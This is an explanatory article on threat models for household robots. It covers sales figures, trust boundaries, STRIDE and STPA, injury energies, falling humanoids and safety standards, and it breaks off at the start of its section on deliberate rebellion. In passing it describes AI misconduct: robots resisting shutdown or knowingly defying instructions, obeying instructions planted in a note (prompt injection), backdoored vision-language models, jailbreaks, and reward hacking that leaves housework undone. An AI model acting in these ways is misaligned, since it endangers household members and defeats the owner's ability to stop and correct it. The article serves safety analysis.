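# Threat models for household robots: malfunction, rebellion and hacking

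## What a threat model of a household robot has to describe

A household robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them inside a private home, mostly without a person steering it. Hashemi and Hung (2025), in *Comprehensive Guide to Home Robot Security*, define household robots by their main use, household chores, and list education, entertainment and therapy as other uses. These robots can injure people, damage property and reveal to outsiders what goes on in a home. A threat model is a written account of what a system can do, what could go wrong with it, who or what could cause that, and what its makers and users do about it. The practice comes from software security, which is usually concerned with attackers. A robot's threat model has to cover more than attackers, because a worn joint or a misjudged distance can also hurt someone.

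The security engineer Adam Shostack popularised a form of threat modelling based on four questions: what is the system, what can go wrong, what do we do about it, and was that enough? For a vacuum cleaner with a camera, the first answer lists the camera, the microphone, the wheels, the battery, the home Wi-Fi, the phone app, the maker's servers and everyone who can reach any of these. The second lists scenarios, such as a stranger watching the kitchen. The third gives a countermeasure for each scenario or a reason for accepting the risk. To answer the fourth, someone has to test the system by logging in from an account with no right to the robot and requesting the camera's picture. They have to repeat the test after the next software update, because an update can change the system described in the first answer.

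Omissions in the first answer carry over into the later ones. If the description covers the robot and the phone but not the maker's support staff, the analyst will miss the threat of an employee looking through the camera.

### The robots now in homes

Most household robots clean something. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, counts almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, up 37% from the year before, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). IFR bases this figure on a sample of suppliers and does not scale it up to the whole industry. It also warns against comparing reports from different years. Growth of 37% implies that about 25 million robots were sold in 2024, but IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) gave 20.1 million for that year. The older report is still useful for proportions. About 97%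 of its consumer robots did domestic tasks, and only 536 units were for care at home. Desktop companions, the small talking robots that sit on a table or follow their owner around, are therefore among the remaining few percent.

*The Evolution of Cleaning Robots* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, groups robots for floors, lawns, pools and windows together and describes them as the most commercially mature part of household robotics. Makers shipped 11.2 million of these robots in the second quarter of 2026, including 7.9 million vacuums, according to 证券时报's *IDC：二季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货量同比增长21.5%*. *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%* (박, 2026) reports from the same IDC data that the vacuums brought in $3.89 billion. That is about $490 per vacuum. Robot mowers, which have blades, sell in smaller numbers. ChannelNews' *Locked Out Of The US, China's Robot Makers Turn To Australia* (2026) cites IDC for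 1.99 million shipped in 2025, up 63.8%.

Robots with legs are still rare in homes, and the statistics hardly separate homes from other buyers. Makers shipped over 49,000 robot dogs in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. 聯合新聞網's *全球四足機器人上半年出貨增92.5% 行業應用成成長引擎* (2026) reports that education, research and home use together took about 60% of the units and brought in less than a third of the revenue, which works out to very roughly $4,500 per dog. IFR counts about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, all taller than 140 cm and for commercial or professional work. Ekonomim's *Endüstriyel robotlara yoğun talep* (2026) adds that the count leaves out consumer models and that many of the machines were used to collect training data for AI. Counterpoint Research's broader count, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), is over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third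 quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year up to then. Most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places. Neither count lists private homes separately. The company 1X opened orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025 at $20,000.

A threat model for a home in 2026 will usually concern a vacuum, and there is far less experience on which to base one for a humanoid. A vacuum can carry a camera past every bedroom, but its motors can do little worse than trip someone. A humanoid can pick up a knife or a kettle, and it can fall on a child. Hashemi and Hung write that a home robot faces more uncertainty than an industrial robot and has more powerful moving parts than other smart home devices.

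The description also has to cover the robot's fleet, meaning all robots of one maker that depend on the same servers, keys or software. Five makers shipped 75% of the vacuums in the second quarter of 2026, according to 박. One of them, ECOVACS (2026), claims that its robots serve more than 38 million households. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those robots are online and share a server, but even a small fraction would be a large fleet. A common-cause event, meaning a single flaw or action that affects many robots at once, would reach many homes whose owners had done nothing wrong.

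### One command in, one picture out

To name the parts of a robot, it helps to borrow a scheme from Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a systematization of research on the security of humanoids. From 89 studies they derived seven layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Physical | Motors, power and mechanical structure |
| Sensing and perception | Turns light, sound and touch into data and recognises the surroundings |
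| Data processing | Runs the fast control loops and combines sensor readings |
| Middleware | Carries messages between the robot's programs |
| Decision-making | Plans and reasons |
| Application | Holds the behaviour for a particular task |
| Social interface | Handles speech, gesture and other dealings with people |

Trust boundaries lie between some of these parts and between the robot and the outside. They are the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. A single command crosses several of them. Designs vary by maker, but a common one works as follows.

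The owner of a robot vacuum taps "clean the kitchen" in its app while on a train. The app sends a short message to the maker's cloud servers, which connect customers with their robots, along with a token to prove that the phone has logged in to the owner's account. The message crosses a trust boundary when it reaches the servers, because the maker does not control the phone. The servers have to check that the token is genuine and that the account owns this robot. Without the ownership check, a customer could command other customers' robots.

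The server then passes the message to the robot over a connection that the robot opened earlier through the home router. The next boundary is at the robot's network software, which has to check that the other end is the maker's server and that the message is not a replay of an old one. These checks do not protect against somebody who controls the server, since the robot has no higher authority to check the server's messages against.

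Inside the robot, the application layer turns the message into a task. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes the rest as three steps. Perception turns sensor data into a map showing obstacles, planning turns the map into a series of waypoints, and control turns the waypoints into motor commands. Most modern robots also have some reactions that skip the planning, such as backing away when something comes too close. In the newest robots, a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements, can replace much of this sequence.

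The programs that do this work exchange their results through the middleware. Designers easily miss this boundary between programs because everything sits inside one casing. If the middleware accepts messages from any program, anyone who can make one program misbehave can drive the wheels without going through the planner. Surve and colleagues cite a scan by other researchers that found over 100 robot systems on the public internet whose middleware accepted movement commands without a login.

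The last crossing is just before the motors. Some robots have a safety controller, a simple, separate circuit or program that limits or stops movement whatever the main computer commands. The controller should treat the main computer, including its AI model and network connection, as less trusted than itself. If a command sets a wheel speed above the limit, the controller should reduce it to the limit, wherever the command came from.

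The camera is a trust boundary, since anyone who can hold something in front of the lens can feed data to the robot. The perception software uses the image to find the table legs. If the owner has asked for a live view, a copy also travels through the middleware and the network software to the cloud and then to the phone. The cloud servers may store it, analyse it or show it to a support worker. The danger along this path is disclosure, which should be prevented where the request for the picture comes in, because every image that leaves the robot answers a request somebody made or a setting somebody chose. A threat model should list each of those requesters by name.

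Besides the app, a robot may take commands by voice, over Bluetooth during set-up, from other devices on the home network, through a connector under the casing, or by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, usually watching through its cameras. The description should list software updates separately, because an update replaces the programs that do the checking. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less" because people can walk up to them. In a home, these people include guests, cleaners and children.

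They argue that the design should determine, at every interface, who may communicate, what they may send, whether the content is within safe limits, and what record is kept. They give two reasons why checking only at the point of entry is not enough. First, tampering in one layer can affect the layers above it. Someone who rewrites low-level software through an engineer's connector can distort the robot's estimate of its own posture, and so mislead its planning, without breaking in over the network. Second, detection may be too slow. Walking and grasping often run on control cycles shorter than 10 milliseconds, so a detector that needs a few seconds can only help explain a fall after it has happened.

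For household use, the scheme needs to include the phone, the account and the servers as separate parts. Its seven layers describe the robot, and it treats the cloud as an aid for learning, telemetry and updates. In the vacuum example, the cloud also relays every ordinary command. Hashemi and Hung recommend moving computation to the cloud because home robots have little computing power and energy to spare. That is sensible engineering, but it means more components must stay uncompromised and online for the robot to work correctly.

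### Five causes of harm

Once the parts are described, a threat model has to describe what can go wrong and through whom. Most scenarios can be sorted by who, if anyone, intended the harm and where the command came from.

| Cause | Who intended the harm | Where the command came from |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part or software fault | Nobody | A sound command that a part failed to carry out, or a command that faulty software produced |
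| Wrong decision by the AI | Nobody | The robot's AI, which misjudged the scene or the instruction |
| Rebellion | The robot's AI, in the sense that it knowingly went against an instruction | The robot's AI, with no attacker involved |
| Compromise | An intruder, who may have wanted only to look around | The intruder, directly or by way of the cloud, an update or the AI |
| Authorised misuse | Someone with legitimate access, or nobody if that person was careless | The normal path, with valid credentials |

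The first two rows together make up malfunction, which means harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Rebellion means that a robot's AI knowingly acts against the instructions of its user or maker, with no attacker involved. One possible form is shutdown resistance, in which an AI system prevents or delays its own shutdown. Compromise means that someone gains control of the robot, or access to its data, without any right to it. Authorised misuse is harm done by someone with legitimate access, such as the maker, a remote operator or a member of the household.

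Suppose a humanoid robot turns away from the sink with a pan in its hand, and its forearm hits a woman on the shoulder. A sensor in the elbow may have reported the wrong angle, so the arm swung wider than the software had ordered. The vision system may have mistaken her dark coat for a shadow, so the AI judged the space to be free. Or the AI may have recognised her and moved anyway, despite an instruction to keep its distance from people. An intruder with a stolen password could have sent the same movement, as could an angry or tired remote operator working for the manufacturer. The woman would see the same swing and have the same bruise in each case. Examining the motors would also reveal little, because in every case except the faulty sensor they may have received exactly the same command and carried it out correctly.

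An experiment by Li and colleagues, summarised by Surve and colleagues, shows how similar two of these causes can be. The researchers disturbed the timing of the computer in a small research humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, by a few millionths of a second at a time. Its balance loop, which runs a thousand times a second, missed deadlines and the robot fell over. Surve and colleagues classify this as an attack, but a badly written background program competing for the same processor could presumably cause the same fall by accident. Their list of 39 attacks also includes a case that needs no attacker: a domestic humanoid whose training rewarded activity near its charging dock might spin on the spot there and leave the housework undone. In the table above, this is a wrong decision by the AI, and the remedy is better training rather than a stronger password.

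Cases are harder to classify when a person causes the robot's movement through its AI. For example, a visitor may leave a note on the fridge with instructions for the robot, and the AI may obey it. This is prompt injection, in which an AI model follows instructions hidden in what it reads, hears or sees as if its user had given them. Although the AI decided wrongly, the case belongs under compromise because the visitor gave the command and intended the harm. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that is planted in software or in a trained model and set off by a chosen signal. It also belongs under compromise if an outsider planted it. A jailbreak is wording that gets an AI model to do what it was trained to refuse. If the owner uses one to get the robot to do something dangerous, that is authorised misuse, because the owner had the right to speak to the robot.

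The hardest distinction to make is between a wrong decision and rebellion, because it depends on whether the AI system knowingly acted against the relevant instruction, which a bystander cannot observe. A threat model should therefore not record "rebellion" just because a robot did not follow an order, since a microphone fault can also cause this.

### Four levels of evidence

Almost anything can go on a list of what might go wrong, so a threat model has to note how far each scenario has been demonstrated, and a scale of four levels is enough for that.

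1. Used against real households, as when strangers took control of robot vacuums in American homes in 2024. For a malfunction, which nobody "uses", the equivalent is that it has happened in a home.
2. Shown on a product on sale. Giaretta and colleagues, whom Surve and colleagues cite, intercepted camera and audio streams that SoftBank's social robot Pepper sent over Wi-Fi without encryption.
3. Shown in a laboratory. Wang and colleagues, also in that survey, planted a backdoor in a vision-language model that controlled a robot arm, and everyday objects set it off.
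4. Argued only, meaning that someone has given reasons why it could happen and nobody has made it happen.

The level applies to the whole scenario, including the type of robot. This is easy to forget when reading the literature. Many entries in the survey by Surve and colleagues start with an experiment on some other machine and end with a sentence about humanoids. For example, researchers have destabilised drones by playing sound at the gyroscope's resonant frequency. A humanoid with a similar sensor would plausibly lose its balance too, but that scenario is still an argument. A reader who copies the entry into a threat model as "demonstrated" has rated it at least one level too high.

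A low level of evidence also does not mean a low probability. In August 2025 Surve and colleagues wrote that no major attack on a humanoid was publicly documented. Only some thousands of these machines were sold that year, and few of them were in homes, so attackers had few targets, and the absence of cases is weak evidence of how well the robots would have withstood an attack. The level of evidence describes how much of a scenario rests on observation, and the scenario's probability and severity are separate estimates.

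### Two ways of finding what can go wrong

Brainstorming tends to produce scenarios that people have seen in films or recent news. Two established methods cover the possible scenarios more evenly, and they work in opposite directions.

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, lists kinds of attack. The name is made of six initials, and an analyst goes along the path of the data and asks about all six at each trust boundary:

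- Spoofing, or pretending to be someone else: an intruder logs in as the owner.
- Tampering: someone on the network changes "kitchen" to "bedroom".
- Repudiation, or denying an action when no record can prove it: a remote operator looks through the camera and says later that he did not.
- Information disclosure: the floor plan of the home reaches a stranger.
- Denial of service: a flood of messages keeps the stop command from getting through.
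- Elevation of privilege, or gaining rights that one should not have: a guest with permission to start the vacuum manages to install software on it.

The method is quick and suits the boundaries described above, but it covers only what an adversary could do. The broken elbow sensor fits none of the six headings, and neither does an AI that misjudges a distance or disregards an instruction. The headings also miss most authorised misuse. If a husband uses his own account to watch his wife through the vacuum, no one has spoofed an identity, tampered with anything or gained extra privileges, and whether the pictures count as "disclosed" depends on what the analyst thinks a husband should be allowed to see.

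System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson at MIT, begins with the losses that must not occur, such as an injury to a person. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For example, the owner controls the robot through the app, the AI controls the arm, and the safety controller can override the AI. Each command in the diagram can be unsafe in four ways. If a child is playing beside the robot, the command "lower the arm" is unsafe to give when her hand is underneath. Withholding it can be unsafe if the arm is holding a pot of boiling water above her head. The command can also come too early or too late, for example before the robot has set the pot down, and it can last too long or stop too soon. After listing the unsafe commands, the analyst asks how each could come about. A failed sensor, a wrong decision, rebellion, an intruder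 and a careless operator are all possible causes of the same unsafe command.

This is an advantage for a machine whose accidents look alike from outside. A safety controller that refuses to lower the arm onto a hand protects the child whatever the cause, and an analyst using STPA can arrive at that measure without first settling whether robots can rebel. STPA is weaker at finding harm that involves no dangerous movement. A stranger who copies pictures from the maker's server gives the robot no command, so the analyst will find this threat only if they listed loss of privacy as a harm at the start and drew the server as part of the system. STPA also gives little help with the attacker's route. An analyst can record "an intruder sends the command" as an explanation without identifying which password, port or update let the intruder in, and whoever has to close that route will need the six questions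 of STRIDE.

A household robot calls for both methods, preferably STPA first, because its list of unsafe commands shows which trust boundaries to examine most closely. Neither method assigns probabilities. With either one, an analyst who models a single robot in a single home will miss the common-cause event, so the model has to include the fleet from the beginning.

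## Harm without an attacker: broken parts, falls and wrong decisions

The energy in a robot's motion, height and motors limits how hard it can hit someone. This limit is the same whether the blow comes from a cracked gear, an AI model's error or an intruder, so it makes sense to calculate it before looking at causes.

A 4 kg robot vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s has a kinetic energy of ½mv² = ½ × 4 × 0.3² = 0.18 joules (J). If a standing 35 kg humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.6 m, it releases potential energy of mgh = 35 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 206 J. That is over a thousand times as much, and the motors may add to it.

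### From joules to injuries

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work next to people. ISO, the international standards body, copied them unchanged into its standard ISO 10218-2 in 2025. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them largely to a project at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force at which the pressure became painful.

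To get from a force to an energy, the specification treats flesh as a spring. When a robot of mass m_R runs into a body part of mass m_H at speed v, the flesh compresses until both move at the same speed. At that moment it stores

U = ½ × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) × v²

A spring of stiffness k compressed by a force F stores energy F²/2k. When F is the pain limit, this is the most energy the robot may transfer to that body part, and the first formula converts that energy into the robot's maximum allowed speed. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, and therefore at least four times the energy.

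*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 130 newtons (N) and a stiffness of 60 N/mm for the lower leg. These correspond to energy limits of 0.14 joules (J) for steady pressure and 0.56 J for a bump. The vacuum puts about 0.17 J into a shin and would have to travel at more than 0.5 m/s to reach the limit for a bump.

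By the same formula, the vacuum would transfer 0.09 J to the forehead of someone lying on the carpet, which is above the limit of about 0.06 J. ISO/TS 15066 makes no allowance for brief contact with the head. A sprung bumper softens the blow, and exceeding a pain limit does not necessarily cause an injury. But the limits are for healthy adults, and they may not protect a toddler, who may well be the person on the carpet.

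For the falling humanoid, skull fracture is a better comparison than pain limits. In the 1940s the neurosurgeon E. S. Gurdjian and his colleagues dropped cadaver heads onto a hard surface and found that it took roughly 45 to 100 J to break the skull. The floor and the robot's own frame would absorb part of its 206 J, but even a quarter of that energy would be about 50 J, which is within that range. The amount that reaches a person depends on where they are standing and which part of the robot hits them.

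| Event or limit | Energy |
|---|---|
| Pain limit, forehead, steady pressure | 0.06 J |
| Pain limit, lower leg, steady pressure | 0.14 J |
| 4 kg vacuum at 0.3 m/s | 0.18 J |
| Pain limit, lower leg, brief contact | 0.56 J |
| Skull fracture in cadaver tests | about 45–100 J |
| 35 kg humanoid collapsing by 0.6 m | 206 J |

The thresholds are much less certain for children and old people. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes tests in which researchers drove a 200 kg mobile robot at 2 and 6 km/h into a child dummy fixed to a wall. The robot's kinetic energy at those speeds was 31 and 278 J, and the falling humanoid's energy is within that range. Injury estimates from older cadavers have very wide margins of error, according to *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

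### What the energy figure leaves out

Most of the energy that injures a person can come from their own fall. The same overview mentions an analysis that predicted severe head injuries from the victim's fall after the robot's first impact. A 70 kg adult whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m releases about 550 J, more than twice as much as the humanoid. Even a vacuum parked in a dark hallway can cause that fall by tripping someone. For an elderly person living alone, such a fall is probably the worst harm an ordinary robot vacuum can cause.

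A robot can also gain energy by falling down stairs. A 4 kg vacuum that falls down a 2.5 m flight gains up to 98 J. Vacuums detect the edge with downward-looking sensors, which dirt can block.

Sharp objects need very little energy to injure someone. The ISO limits apply to blunt contact, but Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested sharp contact in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*. They swung a pendulum carrying a metal wedge, edge or thin sheet at 1 to 2 m/s into pig paws, which stood in for human hands. The masses and speeds imply energies of about 0.7 to 19 J. In 1,080 tests, they counted 107 skin cuts and 7 tendon injuries. Eighty of the cuts happened at an angle of 70 degrees and only 27 at 45 degrees, where the metal tended to slide along the skin.

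These results do not transfer directly to a kitchen, because the paws could swing away from the blow, unlike a hand trapped against a worktop, and pig skin differs in thickness from human skin. They do show that a robot arm moving at an ordinary speed becomes a different hazard once it picks up a knife. ISO made a similar point in its 2025 revision. An engineer can now approve only a particular application, and no longer the robot itself, as safe for working with people, but a home humanoid changes its application every few minutes.

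A robot can cause harm while hardly moving. A gripper can crush a finger while closing slowly, because the motor keeps pushing after contact. A pan of hot oil burns whoever it spills on, however gently the robot tips it. In January 2015, a South Korean woman was napping on her floor when her robot vacuum sucked in her hair, and paramedics had to free her. The vacuum was working as designed, but it could not distinguish hair from dust.

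The battery holds by far the most energy. A 14.4-volt, 5.2-ampere-hour pack, a common size for a robot vacuum, stores about 270,000 J. A damaged cell can release its share as heat and burning gas, possibly at night while the robot charges. The analyst has to list fire separately because limits on speed and force don't affect it.

### Why cutting the power does not make a walking robot safe

Engineers usually make a machine safe by cutting its power. A robot vacuum then stands still on its wheels, but a walking robot has to keep correcting its balance and falls when its motors go slack. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* quotes Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, on this difference between statically and dynamically stable robots. A free drop of 0.6 m takes 0.35 seconds, which leaves a bystander hardly any time to notice the fall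 and step aside.

The robot can instead sit or kneel before it switches off. This works when the owner presses a stop button on a working robot, but not if the computer, motors or battery fails. Brakes that lock the joints when power is lost do not solve the problem either, because a robot with locked legs can still topple. A walking robot's safety controller therefore cannot simply cut the power, which is unsafe when a child is standing next to the robot.

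Roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the vacuum maker iRobot, warns about the danger of falling humanoid robots in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. People walk on springy tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next. Current humanoids have stiff bodies, and powerful motors keep them upright by pumping energy into the legs whenever the robot starts to tip. When this works, the legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if the robot falls anyway, the legs still carry that energy and can swing freely into whatever is nearby.

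Brooks also warns that a full-size humanoid is more dangerous than the half-size ones many people have stood beside and felt safe. If every length doubles, the mass goes up by 2³ = 8, and he concludes that the motors have to put in eight times the energy. The legs would also need to be disproportionately thick, since the strength of a limb grows only with its cross-section. He advises staying at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot, and he doesn't expect such robots to be certified for spaces shared with people until someone builds a safer kind.

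Brooks's factor of eight is too low for a simple fall. The energy of a fall is mgh, and doubling a robot's size multiplies its mass by eight and doubles the height, so the energy rises sixteenfold. A half-size copy of the 35 kg humanoid would weigh 4.4 kg and release 13 J, compared with 206 J for the original. This supports his main point that experience with small humanoids is a poor guide to large ones. Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

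A commenter writing as an employee of Agility Robotics, which makes the walking warehouse robot Digit, replied under the essay that control software can now imitate the springiness earlier models got from fibreglass springs. The commenter said that customers keep the robot physically separate from workers for now, and gave 24 months as a conservative estimate for a robot that could leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, was not persuaded. The reply is of little use for home robots, because a household can't be fenced off from its robot.

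Makers of home humanoids rely on low weight and soft surfaces. 1X builds NEO at about 30 kg, with tendon-like drives and a padded body. Figure AI cut the mass of its third model by 9% and covered it in foam and textiles. Low weight alone gives limited protection, since a 30 kg robot that falls 0.6 m still releases 177 J. Padding helps more, because the average force of an impact is the energy divided by the stopping distance. Stopping a 50 J impact within 1 cm takes an average force of 5,000 N. With 5 cm of foam, the force is 1,000 N, which is still very painful but much less likely to break bone.

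Most published experiments on falling concern damage to the robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a soft covering for the humanoid PM01. The researchers made the robot fall by slipping, tripping over obstacles and losing power. Pressures exceeded 10 megapascals on 674.8 cm² of the robot's surface without the covering and on 142.6 cm² with it. This is a large improvement for the robot, but pressures below 10 megapascals could still be unsafe for a person underneath it, since the limits for people in ISO/TS 15066 are mostly between 1 and 3 megapascals.

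*SafeFall* (2025) instead trains a robot to fall well. Over more than 5,000 falls, the learned movements lowered the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with the robot's normal control program. The robot usually pulls in its legs so that its pelvis lands first, and it stretches out an arm to protect its head and hands. A softer landing also helps anyone underneath, although the outstretched arm may not. A robot without power cannot make any of these movements.

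### Broken parts on record

Robot vacuums and mowers have been in homes for over two decades, but it is hard to say how often they injure people. Hospitals tend to record "vacuum cleaner" or "lawn mower" without noting whether the machine steered itself, and few people report a bruised ankle. Tens of millions of consumer robots are sold every year, so serious injuries from vacuums are probably rare per machine, though there is no reliable figure. For a particular product, recall notices are more useful because they usually identify the defect, the number of units and the injuries known to the maker. An analyst can find them by looking up the exact model in the national recall database.

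Robot mowers deserve more attention than their sales alone would warrant. The biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and her colleagues tested 18 of them on dead hedgehogs in 2021. Every mower had to touch an animal before it reacted, and none detected the smallest young ones. Some models caused severe injuries, while others did no damage. A dead hedgehog is a poor stand-in for a child, and newer mowers often have cameras, but the test does show that one model's safety function is not evidence that another model is safe.

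For humanoids, the most detailed public account of malfunctions is a set of allegations. Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure dismissed him in September because he had warned about its robots. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* goes through the complaint in detail:

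- In impact tests, the Figure 02 produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull.
- A malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator and left a gash 6 mm deep, narrowly missing an employee.
- Another movement came within about 60 cm of kicking a person in the head.
- Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.
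- Managers showed investors a thorough safety plan and cut it back after the funding round had closed.

A company spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called his allegations falsehoods that the company would discredit in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise and a good review only weeks earlier. Figure could point to a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach" and its battery. There seems to be no public report of a ruling or settlement.

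The force claim is physically plausible. If the pain threshold was the 130 N that ISO/TS 15066 gives for the forehead, 20 times that is 2,600 N, and whether that force breaks a skull depends on where it lands and how small the contact area is. For a threat model, these incidents count as allegations about prototypes at a developer's site. Even if a court confirmed all of them, they would show what a strong arm can do when its control fails, but not how often that happens in a product on sale.

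### When the parts work and the decision is wrong

A robot can also do harm when all its motors and sensors are working. In 2016 an American family's robot vacuum ran over a puppy's faeces during a scheduled night-time clean and spread them through the house. Its sensors worked, but its software had no category for faeces. Newer robots recognise far more objects and take more complicated requests, so they can make more kinds of mistakes.

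In one common design, a language model receives the request and a picture or description of the room, then writes a list of steps such as "open the cupboard, take out the pan". Ordinary software carries out the steps, and an engineer can add a check before it does. A vision-language-action model may go from picture and request to movement without writing a plan, so there is less to check. Developers usually train such a model to copy human demonstrations. Unless they add a penalty for danger, a movement that is 2 cm off counts as the same error above an empty table as above a child's fingers.

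Brooks points to another gap in the training. He writes that Figure and Tesla say they collect only visual data, and video does not record how hard a person squeezes. A robot trained on it may copy the way a person holds a glass but still grip the glass, or someone's wrist, too tightly.

A robot's wrong decisions tend to come from one of three kinds of error. The robot may misperceive the scene, for example by mistaking a glass door for an open doorway. It may misinterpret a request, for example by throwing away tablets when someone asks it to clear the bedside table. Or it may interpret both correctly but fail to recognise a danger, as when it puts a soup can in the microwave because the owner wanted hot soup. Better cameras help with the first kind of error but not the third. All three can occur without an attacker, though an attacker can also provoke them.

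Researchers have started to measure this third weakness. Yin and colleagues built *SafeAgentBench* (2024, later revised), a set of 750 tasks in simulated homes, some harmless and some dangerous to people or property. They tested several kinds of planning agents driven by language models. In the revised results, even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the dangerous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Changing the language model made little difference. Only a careless or malicious owner would request some of these tasks, so the benchmark mixes wrong decisions with authorised misuse.

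*IS-Bench* (2025), by Lu and colleagues, comes closer to everyday accidents. Its 161 simulated household scenarios contain 388 risks, many of which arise only while the robot works. The researchers checked whether agents took the right precaution at the right moment, such as turning off the stove after cooking, and found that they often did not. When the researchers told the agents to think about safety step by step, they took more precautions but completed fewer tasks. A maker that sells a robot on how much housework it does therefore has a reason to give up some of those precautions.

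For *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned hospital injury reports and photographs of real rooms into questions about whether an action is acceptable. A model guided by the best set of written rules gave the desired answer in 84.3% of cases. The researchers had chosen the questions because they involved hazards. Far fewer decisions in an ordinary day of housework do, so the error rate in a home would be lower.

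In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put language models in charge of a real robot vacuum and gave them everyday tasks, such as bringing someone the butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people steering the same robot completed 95%. The test measures competence more than safety, but a robot that loses track of its position can fall down the stairs.

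Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests with ones that reason considerably better, so the scores no longer indicate what a robot bought today would do. Good answers to written questions would also not be enough to show that a robot is safe, because a model may correctly identify hot oil as dangerous while the robot still misses the pan handle by 3 cm. The scenarios are still useful as test cases if the tester runs them on the actual robot with its current software.

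### What the safety standards cover

The main safety standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. Vacuums and mowers also come under the IEC 60335 series of appliance standards. ISO 13482 requires makers to assess the risks, remove them by design where possible, then add protective devices, and finally put warnings in the manual about the risks that remain. It lists hazards including batteries, contact with moving parts, loss of stability and wrong autonomous decisions, so it covers most of the causes in this section. It gives makers much less help in showing that a large neural network makes good enough decisions.

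A new edition of the standard is nearly finished. ISO's entry for the final draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, listed it in the approval phase in June 2026, and iTeh Standards' entry of the same title dates the start of that phase to July 2025. The draft covers service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people, but not industrial or medical robots. The 2014 edition applies until ISO publishes the new one.

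ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. In the proposal, which the British standards body BSI put online, its supporters argue that the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover such machines. According to ZDNet Korea, ISO approved the project in May 2025, over 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and publication is expected around May 2028. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, which the experts can still change substantially.

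The draft of ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", however many legs or wheels they have, but only in workplaces closed to the public. It is meant to cover all significant hazards there, in normal use and in misuse that the maker could have foreseen. It explicitly excludes household use, for which it refers makers to other standards such as ISO 13482, and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A company that sells the same humanoid to factories and families could therefore have the factory version certified under ISO 25785-1 in 2028, but the certificate would not apply to the household version.

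## Could a household robot turn on its owner deliberately?

A rebellion would be deliberate, unlike the wrong decisions described so far, and would require five conditions. The robot's AI would have to have an aim that conflicts with an instruction, understand that the two conflict, and have a plan for pursuing the aim anyway. The robot's body would have to be capable of carrying out the plan, and the people nearby would have to have no working way to stop the robot.

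An AI that meets the first two conditions and acts on its aim has rebelled, even if all it does is finish mopping a floor after its owner tells it to stop. Whether anyone gets hurt depends mostly on what the AI plans to do, what the robot's body can do, and whether the robot can be stopped.

| Condition | Robot vacuum | Robot run by a language model | More capable future humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
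| Conflicting aim | No, only programmed routines | Yes, when a task collides with an order to stop | Probably more often, because its tasks would last longer |
| Understanding of the conflict | No | Partly; a model can describe the conflict but may take it for a test | Probably |
| Plan | No | Short plans, mostly in software | Possibly long plans that take people into account |
| Capable body | Can trip someone | Often clumsy | Strong enough to injure |
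| No working stop | Owner can pick it up | Depends on whether the stop bypasses the AI | Hard to stop safely, because it falls without power |

The five conditions are not independent, because a better AI model improves understanding, planning and control of the body all at once. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore understate the risk. If each condition had a 10% probability and all five were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If understanding, planning and control always came together, it would be 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities in homes.

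### How far today's robots meet the conditions

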